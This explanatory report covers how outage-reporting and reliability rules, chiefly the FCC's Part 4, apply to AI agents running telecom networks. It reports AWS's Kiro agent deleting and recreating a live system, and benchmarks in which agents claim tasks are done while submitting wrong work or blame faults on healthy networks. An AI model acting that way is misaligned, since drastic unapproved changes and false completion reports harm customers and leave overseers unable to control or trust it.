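# Regulating Autonomous AI in Telecommunications Through Outage Reporting and Reliability Rules

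## How AI runs telecom networks and how outages are regulated

Autonomous network operation is the use of software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to choose and make changes to a live telecommunications network without a person approving each one. Operators have used simple forms of it for years. Since late 2025, several large operators have also used AI agents on their networks. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using software tools to take a series of actions, such as editing a router's configuration.

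Most countries have no rule written for AI that runs telecom networks, but many have older rules that require operators to report outages, keep their networks reliable and tell customers or other authorities when service fails. An outage here is a loss of service, or a degradation serious enough to meet the applicable rule's definition. Because these rules mostly depend on the effect of a failure, they can cover one caused by an AI system. How well they fit depends on what the AI does in the network and how each rule is worded.

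### The network and its control loops

A mobile network has three main parts, which engineers call domains. The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the base stations and antennas that exchange signals with phones. The core is a smaller set of central systems that check each subscriber's identity, set up calls and data sessions, and connect them to the internet and other networks. Transport consists of the fibre, microwave links and routers that carry traffic between the RAN and the core. A fixed broadband network has a similar structure, with cables to the home in place of radio. Staff in a network operations centre watch the alarms from every domain and repair faults remotely or send a technician.

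The number of people who lose service depends largely on the fault's location. A broken base station affects nearby users, and neighbouring stations often cover part of the affected area. A fault in the core network or the main transport routers can cut off millions of subscribers at once, even if their local base stations are working.

Automation in any of these domains works as a control loop that measures, analyses, decides, acts and then measures again. One such loop went live in Japan on 19 June 2026. According to NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Becomes First in Japan to Deploy Nokia's AI-powered MantaRay AutoPilot* (2026), the operator's staff set a quality target, such as a minimum data speed in a certain area. The system collects data on traffic and communication quality from the base stations. Nokia's AI compares the data with the target and decides which settings to change and when. It sends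 its instructions to a second Nokia product, MantaRay SON, which reconfigures the base stations remotely.

The full cycle can take as little as 15 minutes. Before AutoPilot, MantaRay SON ran it once a day. AutoPilot also works out which changes to apply and measures whether they helped, which engineers previously had to do themselves.

Some loops run far faster. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a publication from an association of mobile operators, gives a range of 10 milliseconds to one second for near-real-time radio optimisation. No person can approve individual changes at that speed, so engineers can control them only by setting limits in advance. With a 15-minute loop, an operator could in principle have a person approve changes, so leaving that person out is a choice.

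### The scale from Level 0 to Level 5

The industry measures autonomy on a six-level scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom companies. In TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), Level 0 means manual operation with some help from monitoring tools. At Level 1, the system carries out specific repetitive subtasks that staff have configured beforehand. At Level 2, it also runs closed loops for particular units under fixed rules. At Level 3, it adjusts itself to changing conditions in certain domains, under policies that staff can reprogram. At Level 4, it makes decisions across several domains, using prediction and AI models that continue to learn. Level 5 extends this to every service and domain, including partners' networks, over the whole life of a service.

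3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has a matching scale that divides the work into five tasks. Four correspond to the control loop. 3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines the fifth, intent handling, as translating an operator's or customer's goal into detailed operations and checking whether the network met that goal. The table shows the division of labour in 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, with TM Forum's names for the levels.

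| Level | Awareness (measure) | Analysis | Decision | Execution (act) | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | People | People | Both | People |
| 2, partial | Both | Both | People | System | People |
| 3, conditional | System | Both | Both | System | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
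| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

A network's autonomy level does not by itself show whether a person approved a given change. At Level 2, people make the decision, but that decision may be a rule an engineer wrote months earlier, which the system has applied thousands of times since. 3GPP also provides that a decision a person has reviewed overrides the system's own at every level, including Level 5, but this does not address changes that nobody reviewed.

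TM Forum awards a level to a "scenario", meaning one kind of task in one domain, such as fault management in the RAN, rather than to a whole network. Telecoms Tech News (2026) reports that NBN Co, Australia's wholesale broadband operator, earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026 together with the equipment maker Ericsson. The validation covers service assurance on NBN Co's fixed wireless network, specifically the handling of atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades service. An AI agent predicts the degradation, isolates the cause and carries out a fix. It can also roll the network back to its earlier settings. No person intervenes in what Ericsson calls the standard operational flow, but that does not tell us what happens outside that flow, or how often.

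By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. In its survey, 21% of respondents rated themselves at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. NGMN Alliance places most operators at Level 2 or 3, but the consultancy Accenture puts 79% of telecom networks at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's article *Verizon*. These estimates are hard to reconcile, though differences in sampling and scoring probably explain some of the gap. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or higher by 2030, while Accenture found that 22% expect to reach Level 4 by then.

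### What AI does alone in 2026, and where people still approve

In June 2023, BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, found that most telecom AI was still in development (BEREC, 2023). Market players told BEREC that AI would become normal in their operations in roughly six to ten years. Some of it arrived sooner, though unevenly, and the same company may trust AI with one job but not another.

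At DOCOMO, AutoPilot retunes base stations with no manual step. For complex faults, the company uses a different system, live since 4 February 2026, in which several AI agents analyse traffic and alarms from more than a million network devices. According to NTT DOCOMO's *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026), these agents identify the suspected point of failure and recommend actions to maintenance engineers. The engineers still choose the remedy. The company says the agents have cut response times for such faults by more than half.

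Deutsche Telekom limits its AI's autonomy according to how critical a change is. Its RAN Guardian Agent, built with Google's Gemini models and launched in Germany in November 2025, prepares the radio network for crowds. According to BTW Media, the agent scans online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that it autonomously triggered over 100 remedial actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February 2026 Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load.

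Deutsche Telekom is now using a system named MINDR to extend the approach to the transport and core domains, where a mistake could affect far more people. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company is keeping human approval for critical changes. However, the line between approved and autonomous changes is unclear. BTW Media says one component of RAN Guardian executes "approved recommendations", while Deutsche Telekom says the agent triggers actions autonomously. These accounts can both be true if staff approved a category of action once and the agent then used that permission many times. After an outage, an investigator would need to know whether staff had approved the particular change or only its category.

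At Verizon, in the United States, the difficulty is telling AI apart from ordinary automation. Its network made more than 70 million automatic configuration changes in 2025. Yago Tenorio, the chief technology officer, told Fierce Network that rule-based scripts made all of them and that no language model was involved. The changes still count as autonomous network operation because nobody approved them one by one. AI increasingly writes the scripts, which then go through the same quality control as Verizon's other code. If an AI-written script caused an outage, the AI's contribution would have been writing the script, perhaps months earlier.

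Verizon has since gone further in a pilot. Verizon's *Architecting autonomy* describes agents that run around the clock, change configurations, reset network elements and open a high-priority ticket when they need a person. The company says problems that took engineers hours to diagnose and correct now take under two minutes.

Elsewhere, operators usually introduce autonomy gradually. An executive at the French operator Orange, quoted in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), described a progression from assisting staff, to recommending actions, to acting within set boundaries, and finally to coordinating work across domains. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, likewise treats agents that decide and act unsupervised as the longer-term ambition, and says that most agents for now analyse data and make recommendations. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research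 firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

The NGMN Alliance distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. Its publication recommends that agents test changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, and that operators start agents in a supervised mode and extend their authority as they prove reliable. It also recommends rollback and a kill switch that shuts an agent down in an orderly way. These measures are part of change management, the usual practice of testing, approving, staging and reversing changes to a live network. The Alliance does not set standards, so operators can choose which measures to adopt unless a law requires them. The Alliance also says existing frameworks provide too little guidance on how engineers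 should receive escalations from agents or override the agents.

Responsibility is unsettled between companies too. The NGMN Alliance holds operators accountable for every action their agents initiate. Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* reports that Nokia and Ericsson, when asked who would be liable for an AI-caused outage, both said it would depend on the contract, the design of the deployment, the authority the operator had given the agent, the applicable law and the facts. Outage rules usually avoid this problem by placing the duty on the operator that serves the customers, whoever supplied the software.

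### Three kinds of rule

Outage reporting rules require an operator to notify a regulator after a failure passes a reporting threshold, which may combine the number of users, the duration and the kind of service. Some thresholds use user-minutes, the number of users potentially affected multiplied by the minutes the outage lasts. An outage that affects 10,000 users for an hour comes to 600,000 user-minutes. The first notice typically gives the scale of the failure and a later report gives its cause, so any mention of the AI's role will usually appear in the later report.

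Reliability duties apply before an outage and require operators to prevent failures or limit their effects. Some are much more specific than others. A duty to take "appropriate" measures leaves the operator to decide which parts of the network an AI agent may act on, and the regulator to dispute that decision afterwards. A duty to keep physically separate circuits for emergency calls is easy to check but does not affect how software approves changes. Either kind can constrain AI without mentioning it. For example, a general requirement to test changes before they go live would apply equally to changes made by an AI agent and by an engineer.

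Disclosure covers how the information is then shared. An operator may have to warn customers, publish an explanation or alert the emergency services, and a regulator may publish the reports it receives, release only totals or keep them confidential. A detailed account of an AI failure is little help to another operator about to install the same software if the regulator keeps it confidential.

An AI incident is roughly an event in which an AI system's operation or malfunction causes harm or disruption, and it may not qualify as an outage under any of these rules. India has a standard for recording AI incidents in telecoms, which uses its own definition, but most places have only laws on outages.

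### Four parts automation can play in an outage

The plainest case is an automated system that starts the outage. It makes a change, the change is wrong, and service fails.

An automated system can also approve the change that starts an outage, whether the change comes from an engineer or another program. Because AI agents can produce hallucinated commands, the NGMN Alliance recommends simulation and a final automatic check on agents' commands before they reach live equipment. Both safeguards can fail. For example, a harmful change can pass the simulation if the digital twin lacks a dependency that exists in the real network.

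Third, automation can fail to detect the problem. A monitoring system may have no alarm for that kind of fault, or may group the one important alarm with hundreds of trivial ones. The risk grows when the same system makes changes and evaluates their results, as AutoPilot does at DOCOMO, because an error in how it measures quality would affect both its choice of settings and its evaluation of them.

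Lastly, automation can spread an outage or slow the recovery. Software that reroutes traffic away from a failed link may overload the next one. Devices that reconnect all at once can flood the core with requests just as it restarts, and engineers' repair tools may depend on the network that is down. The NGMN Alliance warns that AI agents in different domains may also take conflicting actions because each has different information about the network's condition.

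One outage can involve several of these, with people responsible for the remaining steps. None of the four requires AI. Most large outages with good public documentation, such as those at Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia, involved human error or conventional automation. They show how networks fail and how the rules respond, but they provide only indirect evidence about AI.

### Three test events and four questions

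Since the public record has so few AI failures, three invented events serve as test cases for each country's rules.

In the long outage, an AI agent makes a faulty change that cuts off 2 million users for three hours. The outage is so large that customers, journalists and the regulator all know about it the same day.

In the short outage, a faulty automatic change cuts off 400,000 users for 12 minutes, until a rollback restores service. The safeguards worked, but late. Where the outage falls below the reporting threshold, it is a near miss, meaning a failure that a person or system reversed before it did reportable harm. It may still be a useful warning, because the same change could have caused the long outage if the rollback had failed.

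In the slow degradation, an AI radio controller lowers data speeds by 40% for 20,000 users in one district for two months. Nobody loses service entirely. One possible cause is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data, for example after new housing changes the district's traffic. A badly chosen target could also cause it. Suppose the operator has set the controller to keep speeds above 50 megabits per second. If speeds in the district fall from 100 to 60, users lose 40% of their speed, but the controller still meets its target, so no alarm sounds. With a 15-minute loop, the controller would run about 5,760 cycles in two months, and an investigator would have to find the harmful adjustments among them.

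Measured in user-minutes, the three events rank in an unexpected order.

| Event | Users | Duration | User-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | 2,000,000 | 180 minutes | 360 million |
| Short outage | 400,000 | 12 minutes | 4.8 million |
| Slow degradation | 20,000 | 60 days (86,400 minutes) | 1,728 million if every minute counts in full |

The slow degradation totals nearly five times as many user-minutes as the long outage. Weighting each minute by the 40% loss of speed reduces the total to about 691 million, still almost twice that of the long outage. Under a rule that counts only complete loss of service, the total is zero. Whether the short outage must be reported also depends on how the rule is written. A threshold of one million user-minutes would cover it, but adding a minimum duration of 30 minutes would exclude it.

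Four questions apply to each event under each set of rules. First, is the event reportable? This depends on the threshold and whether degraded service counts as an outage. Second, would the report show the AI's role? An operator can truthfully give the cause as "configuration error" without mentioning that an agent wrote the configuration or that another system approved it. Third, did any rule limit the AI beforehand, for instance by requiring a test, a staged rollout, a working rollback or a person's approval? Fourth, does only the regulator see the result, or do customers, the emergency services and other operators that run the same software see it too?

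## Cloud outages started by automated systems

On 19 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, interfered with each other and deleted the internet addresses of a database that many other services needed. The outage lasted more than 14 hours. Amazon's account describes conventional automation and does not mention AI, but it shows in unusual detail how software can trigger an outage.

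### How the AWS automation deleted its own addresses

Programs find the database, DynamoDB, through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components that keep DynamoDB's DNS records current in the company's Northern Virginia region. A DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread traffic across the service, and regularly produces a new plan for using them. Three DNS Enactors apply the plans independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

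The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then started applying the plan but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor finally reached the DynamoDB record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
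4. The faster Enactor ran a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. This deleted the old plan that was now in force, along with every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to run in a particular order. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

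AI agents could fail in the same way. An engineer approves an agent's plan based on the state of the network at that moment, but the network may change before the agent acts. The risk is higher if several agents work at once. CMOtech reports that in Verizon's pilot, a master agent launches multiple specialised agents when it detects a problem.

### Why recovery took so long

AWS engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 AM, about two and a half hours after the outage began. The disruption continued until 2:20 PM because other automated systems had fallen behind or started to malfunction.

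EC2, which rents out virtual servers, was the worst affected. Its management software must check in with each physical server every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the management software.

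New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog of network settings left some without working connections. Automatic health checks treated these servers as faulty and repeatedly removed equipment from service and returned it, even though some of it was healthy. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off this automatic response, which brought the healthy equipment back into service.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit would work equally well on an AI agent, because it restricts the size of an action regardless of how the software chose it.

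### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, AWS had a much smaller interruption involving Kiro, its AI coding agent. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro resolve a problem without intervening. According to The Decoder, Kiro deleted and recreated a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour interruption. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

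Employees told the Financial Times that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, also reports that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and "not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but Amazon told the Financial Times that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

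Amazon does not deny that an AI tool was involved, and the Financial Times also reported the problem with permissions. They disagree mainly about which to call the cause. An outage form with one "cause" field would list the permissions problem under Amazon's account and the AI tool under the Financial Times's.

| Reported fact | Likely entry under "cause" | Would the entry show AI? |
|---|---|---|
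| Kiro deleted and recreated the system | Faulty change by an AI agent | Yes |
| The engineer had overly broad permissions | Access-control misconfiguration | No |
| No second person approved the change | Change-management failure | No |

Amazon's point about prevention is reasonable, since narrower permissions could have stopped the deletion whatever Kiro tried to do. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. But an entry that mentions only permissions would give no one a reason to ask why the agent chose such a drastic repair, and a regulator counting AI-related outages would miss the event.

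The same problem arose in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that in one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user error to have too broad an effect. The AI only gave advice, so even a form with a question about whether an AI agent had changed anything would not have recorded its role.

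How much the public learns about an outage also depends on company policy. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has broad and significant customer impact and meets further criteria, such as affecting a large share of a service's infrastructure. AWS published a detailed account of the October outage. TechRadar reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never published it.

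### No public case at a telecom operator

As of early December 2026, no operator, regulator or news organisation appears to have publicly attributed a telecom outage to an AI agent, but a wave of US technology failures in November 2026 raised suspicions about AI. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) lists grounded flights, broken cash machines and problems with Outlook and iCloud, none of which is a telecom outage. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) considers a coordinated attack, faster software changes and long-overlooked weaknesses as possible explanations.

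This is weak evidence that no AI agent has caused a telecom outage, because operators often say little about causes. When Verizon's network failed in January 2026, the company announced that it had resolved the problem but didn't specify the cause (Nusca, 2026, *Verizon hit with a major U.S. outage*). A month later, Fierce Network's opinion piece *Is four nines the new five nines?* still treated the precise cause as possibly unknown. When T-Mobile customers reported problems on 18 November 2026, the carrier had confirmed neither an outage nor a cause by the time International Business Times published *T-Mobile Down?* (2026). These cases suggest that outsiders would have had trouble finding out if AI was responsible, not that it was.

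If the public learned of AI's role in, say, one of every ten outages that AI agents cause, there would be a 73% chance that nobody outside the companies knew of its role in any of the first three. The true number of these outages may still be low, since most telecom agents only make recommendations for people to approve.

### Error rates in tests

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents make mistakes in 480 configuration tasks on small networks of emulated routers. For each task, an agent received a goal in plain language and had 20 turns to inspect, change and test the network. Hidden tests then checked whether the network behaved as requested.

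The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning off, passed 85.2% of the tasks and submitted wrong work in 3.3% of runs. The much smaller Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning on, submitted correct work in only 9.4% of runs and wrong work in 46%, so about five out of six of its submissions were wrong. These errors are especially worrying for an operator because the agent reports that the job is done. In one failed run, an agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own scheme, which was internally consistent but did not fit the task.

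The pass rates may also be too high, because the tests did not check for every side effect. A configuration could pass while breaking connections outside the task.

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, measured that kind of damage directly. They gave agents 231 broken configurations, for networks of up to 754 nodes, and compared each network's behaviour before and after the repair. They used two scores:

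- Fix score = requirements fixed ÷ (requirements fixed + left unfixed + newly broken)
- Regression rate = requirements newly broken ÷ the same total

An agent using GPT-5 mini had a fix score of 45.2% and a regression rate of 4.4%. When it could check its edits with a verifier, a program that calculates how a configuration would direct traffic, the regression rate fell to 1.3%. The fix score also fell, to 40.8%, perhaps because the agent edited more cautiously. Supplying the whole problem at the start raised the fix score to 49.1% without increasing regressions, but the agent still left about half of the problem unsolved.

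*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on hundreds of network incidents. Larger models were better at detecting problems, but they still struggled to locate the fault and identify its cause.

Every incident in that test involved a real fault. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents on healthy networks. In 72 of its 200 scenarios, the network was working but a trouble ticket reported a fault. The three agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5, scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 when the fault was real and the ticket accurate. On the healthy networks, they reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs in which they gave an answer. They typically disproved the original complaint, then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame.

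Vague tickets made this worse. When the researchers removed details such as addresses and device names from the tickets, one agent reported a nonexistent fault in 74% of the runs it answered. Such a mistake wastes an engineer's time if the agent can only make recommendations, but an agent with permission to make repairs could change a network that was working properly.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) found that four agents could handle basic configuration but became unstable on expert-level tasks, where they repeated ineffective commands or destroyed partly correct configurations.

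Results from a live cloud network look much better. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in which separate agents plan, carry out and verify repairs. The system blocks any action that could affect too many devices or services, and restores the earlier settings if checks fail. Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that it resolved over 90% of well-understood incidents without human help. It made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs visibly affected customers.

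The system's familiar workload and strict limits may explain much of the difference from the laboratory results. But Malik does not give the number of incidents, so the total number of errors is unclear. For 10,000 repairs, a 5% rate would mean 500 unnecessary changes to a live network.

There is less evidence from mobile networks. *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026) describes an AI planner that monitored a live 5G core on a testbed and decided when to split up some of the core's functions. The main campaign covered 63 runs and 7,150 events, but the planner handled only synthetic events and never reconfigured the core, so the experiment could not show how often the planner's decisions would have interrupted service.

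These error rates can't be converted directly into an outage rate, because newer models may do better than the ones tested and the harm from a bad change depends on how quickly it is reversed. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a test of safe autonomy must show whether the agent would have rolled back a harmful change. *NetConfArena* does not cover rollback. The survey also warns that a change can be correct once complete but unsafe while the agent is applying it.

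### Suppliers outside the reporting rules

Cloud outages matter for telecoms because operators depend on similar platforms and suppliers. Network functions that once needed dedicated equipment can now run as software in the cloud. PhoneArena's *Verizon is tight-lipped about outage cause* quotes one academic's unconfirmed theory that a failed update to one of these functions disabled others in January 2026.

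Suppliers also provide the automation. *Google Cloud unveils AI framework for telecoms networks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google Cloud is offering operators a framework that combines AI agents with a digital twin. The Japanese operator KDDI has turned to Blue Planet for autonomous networking, according to *What's up with… KDDI, Nvidia, Telia* (TelecomTV, 2026). Verizon says it simultaneously runs AI orchestration applications from multiple vendors on live platforms.

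A cloud provider's failure can become a communications outage. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the AWS failure in October 2025 disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. A mobile core hosted in the affected AWS region might have kept working at first, because virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy. But any function that relied on DynamoDB could have failed immediately, and the operator could have had trouble adding capacity or replacing failed servers for much of the next 14 hours.

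When a cloud failure disrupts telecom service, outage rules would usually require the telecom operator to report it, even though the cloud company would hold the evidence of its cause. The operator could truthfully write "cloud platform failure" without knowing whether an AI agent was involved. AWS publishes its summaries only after it has closed an issue, and only for events that meet its own criteria. An operator that needs more information, or needs it sooner, must negotiate for it in its contract, which may be difficult for a small customer of a very large supplier.

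A regulator can also miss a shared cause when operators report outages separately. If one supplier's faulty agent disrupted ten operators, the regulator might receive ten seemingly unrelated reports, or none if each outage fell below the reporting threshold. The connection would be easier to find if reports named the supplier and software version. Some laws, such as the European Union's network security rules, also place duties on cloud companies, but where rules apply only to telecom operators, the regulator depends on what the supplier tells its customers.

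## The AT&amp;T and Verizon outages and US outage reporting

A US operator must report an outage even when a supplier owns the equipment that failed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecom regulator, sets this duty in Part 4 of its rules and adopted the current reporting system in 2004. Part 4 applies to any facilities that a company owns, operates, leases or otherwise uses, so it should cover a mobile core that an operator runs on a rented cloud platform.

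### Who must report, and how quickly

Part 4 covers companies that provide wireless, wireline, cable or satellite service, interconnected VoIP (internet calling that connects to ordinary phone numbers) or Signaling System 7, an older system for setting up calls between networks. Resellers, which sell service over another company's network, must report too. The cable industry's trade association asked the FCC to exempt resellers, but the FCC refused in its *Third Report and Order* (2026) because resellers can see how an outage affects their own subscribers and the network's owner often cannot.

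An outage under Part 4 is a "significant degradation" in a user's ability to "establish and maintain a channel of communications" because a provider's network has failed or is performing badly. It becomes reportable only if it lasts at least 30 minutes and also meets a second test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements*, a wireless outage can do so in any of these ways:

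- It potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes of phone service, including data on second-generation (2G) or older networks.
- It disables a mobile switching centre, which connects calls for a large area.
- It affects at least 667 OC3-minutes. An OC3 is a transport circuit that carries about 155 megabits per second.
- It potentially affects a 911 emergency call centre or a facility of the 988 suicide and crisis line.

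A 30-minute outage reaches 900,000 user-minutes if it affects 30,000 users. A ten-hour outage needs only 1,500.

When a switch fails, wireless operators estimate the number of users affected by multiplying the number of large cell sites disabled by their average number of users per site. An operator with 100 million users and 50,000 such sites averages 2,000 users per site, so a failure that disables 15 sites for 30 minutes just reaches the threshold. The formula omits sites that stay on the air but work badly, which is the more likely result of a poor decision by an AI radio controller.

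Operators file their reports in the FCC's Network Outage Reporting System (NORS). Every deadline runs from when the operator discovers the outage.

| Type of outage | Notification | Initial report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless, wireline, cable, satellite or Signaling System 7 | 120 minutes | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Interconnected VoIP, with a possible effect on a 911 or 988 facility | 240 minutes | Not required | 30 days |
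| Interconnected VoIP, with complete loss of service and at least 900,000 user-minutes | 24 hours | Not required | 30 days |

If the outage could affect a 911 call centre, the company must also alert the centre within 30 minutes. The alert must include the best-known cause, if the company has one, and the company must send a first update within two hours.

### The three test events under Part 4

The long outage totals 360 million user-minutes, 400 times the threshold, and is clearly reportable if its 2 million users lose phone service. If it starts at noon and the operator notices at once, it passes the 30-minute mark at 12:30 PM. The notification is then due by 2:30 PM, half an hour before service returns at 3 PM.

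The answer could change if the same 2 million people lost only their home internet. In January 2021, a new traffic filter overloaded three Verizon routers and disrupted internet service in the northeastern United States for 78 minutes. Verizon told the FCC that it had previously installed similar filters on the live network without testing them, but that this one was much larger. According to the FCC's *January 26, 2021 Verizon Internet Outage* (2021), no rule required companies to report internet outages, so the agency had to investigate for itself. Verizon could not say how many customers the outage had affected.

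The user-minute test still counts wireless data only on 2G or older networks, and it has no equivalent for home broadband. The OC3 test narrows this gap a little because it applies to transport circuits whatever service they carry. Its threshold of 667 OC3-minutes is equivalent to losing about 22 OC3 circuits, or 3.4 gigabits per second of capacity, for 30 minutes. An AI agent that took down a main transport link could easily exceed that, even if the link carried only internet traffic.

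The short outage totals 4.8 million user-minutes, more than five times the threshold, but the operator does not have to report it because it lasts 12 minutes, well under the minimum duration.

A small delay in recovery could reverse that result. The FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022) measures an outage until every affected customer has full service again. If the rollback took effect after 12 minutes but some phones needed another 20 minutes to reconnect, the outage would last 32 minutes and the operator would have to report it.

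Faster automatic repair is good for customers, but it also means that operators report fewer bad changes to the FCC. If agents can reverse their own mistakes almost as fast as Verizon says its pilot agents fix other problems, an operator could have hundreds of failed changes a year without reporting any of them.

The slow degradation is almost certainly not reportable. Users can still make calls and open connections when speeds drop from 100 to 60 megabits per second, so the drop probably isn't an outage under the FCC's definition. Even if it were, the user-minute test would exclude the lost speed because the data service is newer than 2G. The OC3 test wouldn't be met either, since no transport circuit has failed.

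The result would be different if the controller also caused calls to drop. With 20,000 users, 45 minutes of seriously degraded phone service is enough to reach 900,000 user-minutes. But the operator would first have to notice the dropped calls and decide that the degradation was "significant".

| Event | User-minutes of phone service | At least 30 minutes? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | 360 million | Yes | Yes |
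| Short outage | 4.8 million | No | No |
| Slow degradation | None, if calls still work | Yes | No |

### How one configuration error disconnected AT&T's customers

On 22 February 2024, AT&T Mobility, AT&T's wireless arm, lost voice and 5G data service nationwide. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) attributes the outage to an employee's error and does not mention AI. Conventional automation then turned that error into a nationwide outage.

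| Time (US Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:42 AM | During routine overnight maintenance, an employee puts a misconfigured network element into service |
| 2:45 AM | The network enters "protect mode" and disconnects every device |
| Almost two hours later | Engineers finish rolling back the change |
| 5:00 AM | AT&T has restored the infrastructure of FirstNet, the national network for first responders |
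| 5:53 AM | AT&T starts to notify FirstNet customers |
| 7:05 AM | AT&T makes its first public statement |
| 12:30 PM | The number of phones registered on the network returns to normal |
| Afternoon | Some calls, including 911 calls, continue to fail before full service returns |

The new element was meant to add capacity and functions. AT&T's procedures required a peer review of the element's configuration, but nobody carried one out. A second employee then loaded the unapproved change onto the live network, and no control stopped it.

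Once the element was running, it sent faulty traffic to the next piece of equipment, which passed it further into the network. The FCC found that proper controls on that equipment would have prevented the outage. Without them, the network's last defence was protect mode, an automatic response that disconnects the voice and 5G data systems from the cell towers. This kept the error from spreading to other systems but cut off all of AT&T's wireless customers.

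Some customers still had no service after the element was removed, because every phone had to register with the network again and they all tried at once. The registration systems could not handle the load, so engineers had to shut off access to congested systems and reboot equipment. As in the AWS outage of October 2025, a system that handled normal traffic failed during a mass recovery that its operators had not prepared for.

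The AT&T outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911. A phone that cannot register on its own network can usually still reach 911 in "SOS mode". That worked for AT&T customers whose phones connected to another company's tower, but not for those whose phones stayed attached to an AT&T tower.

If all 125 million devices were offline for the first two hours, those two hours alone account for 15 billion user-minutes, more than 16,000 times the reporting threshold. But Part 4 would not have required a report if AT&T had reconnected every phone within 29 minutes.

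The FCC also criticised AT&T's testing. Laboratory tests had not revealed the misconfiguration or how it might affect the wider network, and any tests after installation were inadequate because they missed a problem that began within three minutes. Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment that lacked the same controls and added them. It later adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that the required peer review has taken place.

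No FCC rule cited in these findings would have required the peer review in advance. The agency judged AT&T against the company's own procedures and industry best practices. It referred the case to its enforcement staff for possible violations of Part 4 and Part 9, which covers 911 service. In a later notice, the FCC said recent outage data showed the need for careful preparation before any change to a live network, and it pointed operators to best practices that were already about a decade old.

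### If an AI agent had made the change

Most of the FCC's findings, including the missing peer review, the poor tests and the lack of an approval control, would matter just as much if an AI agent had configured the element. AT&T's new procedure would also restrain an agent, but it would protect less if the reviewer were a second agent built on the same model, because both might make the same mistake.

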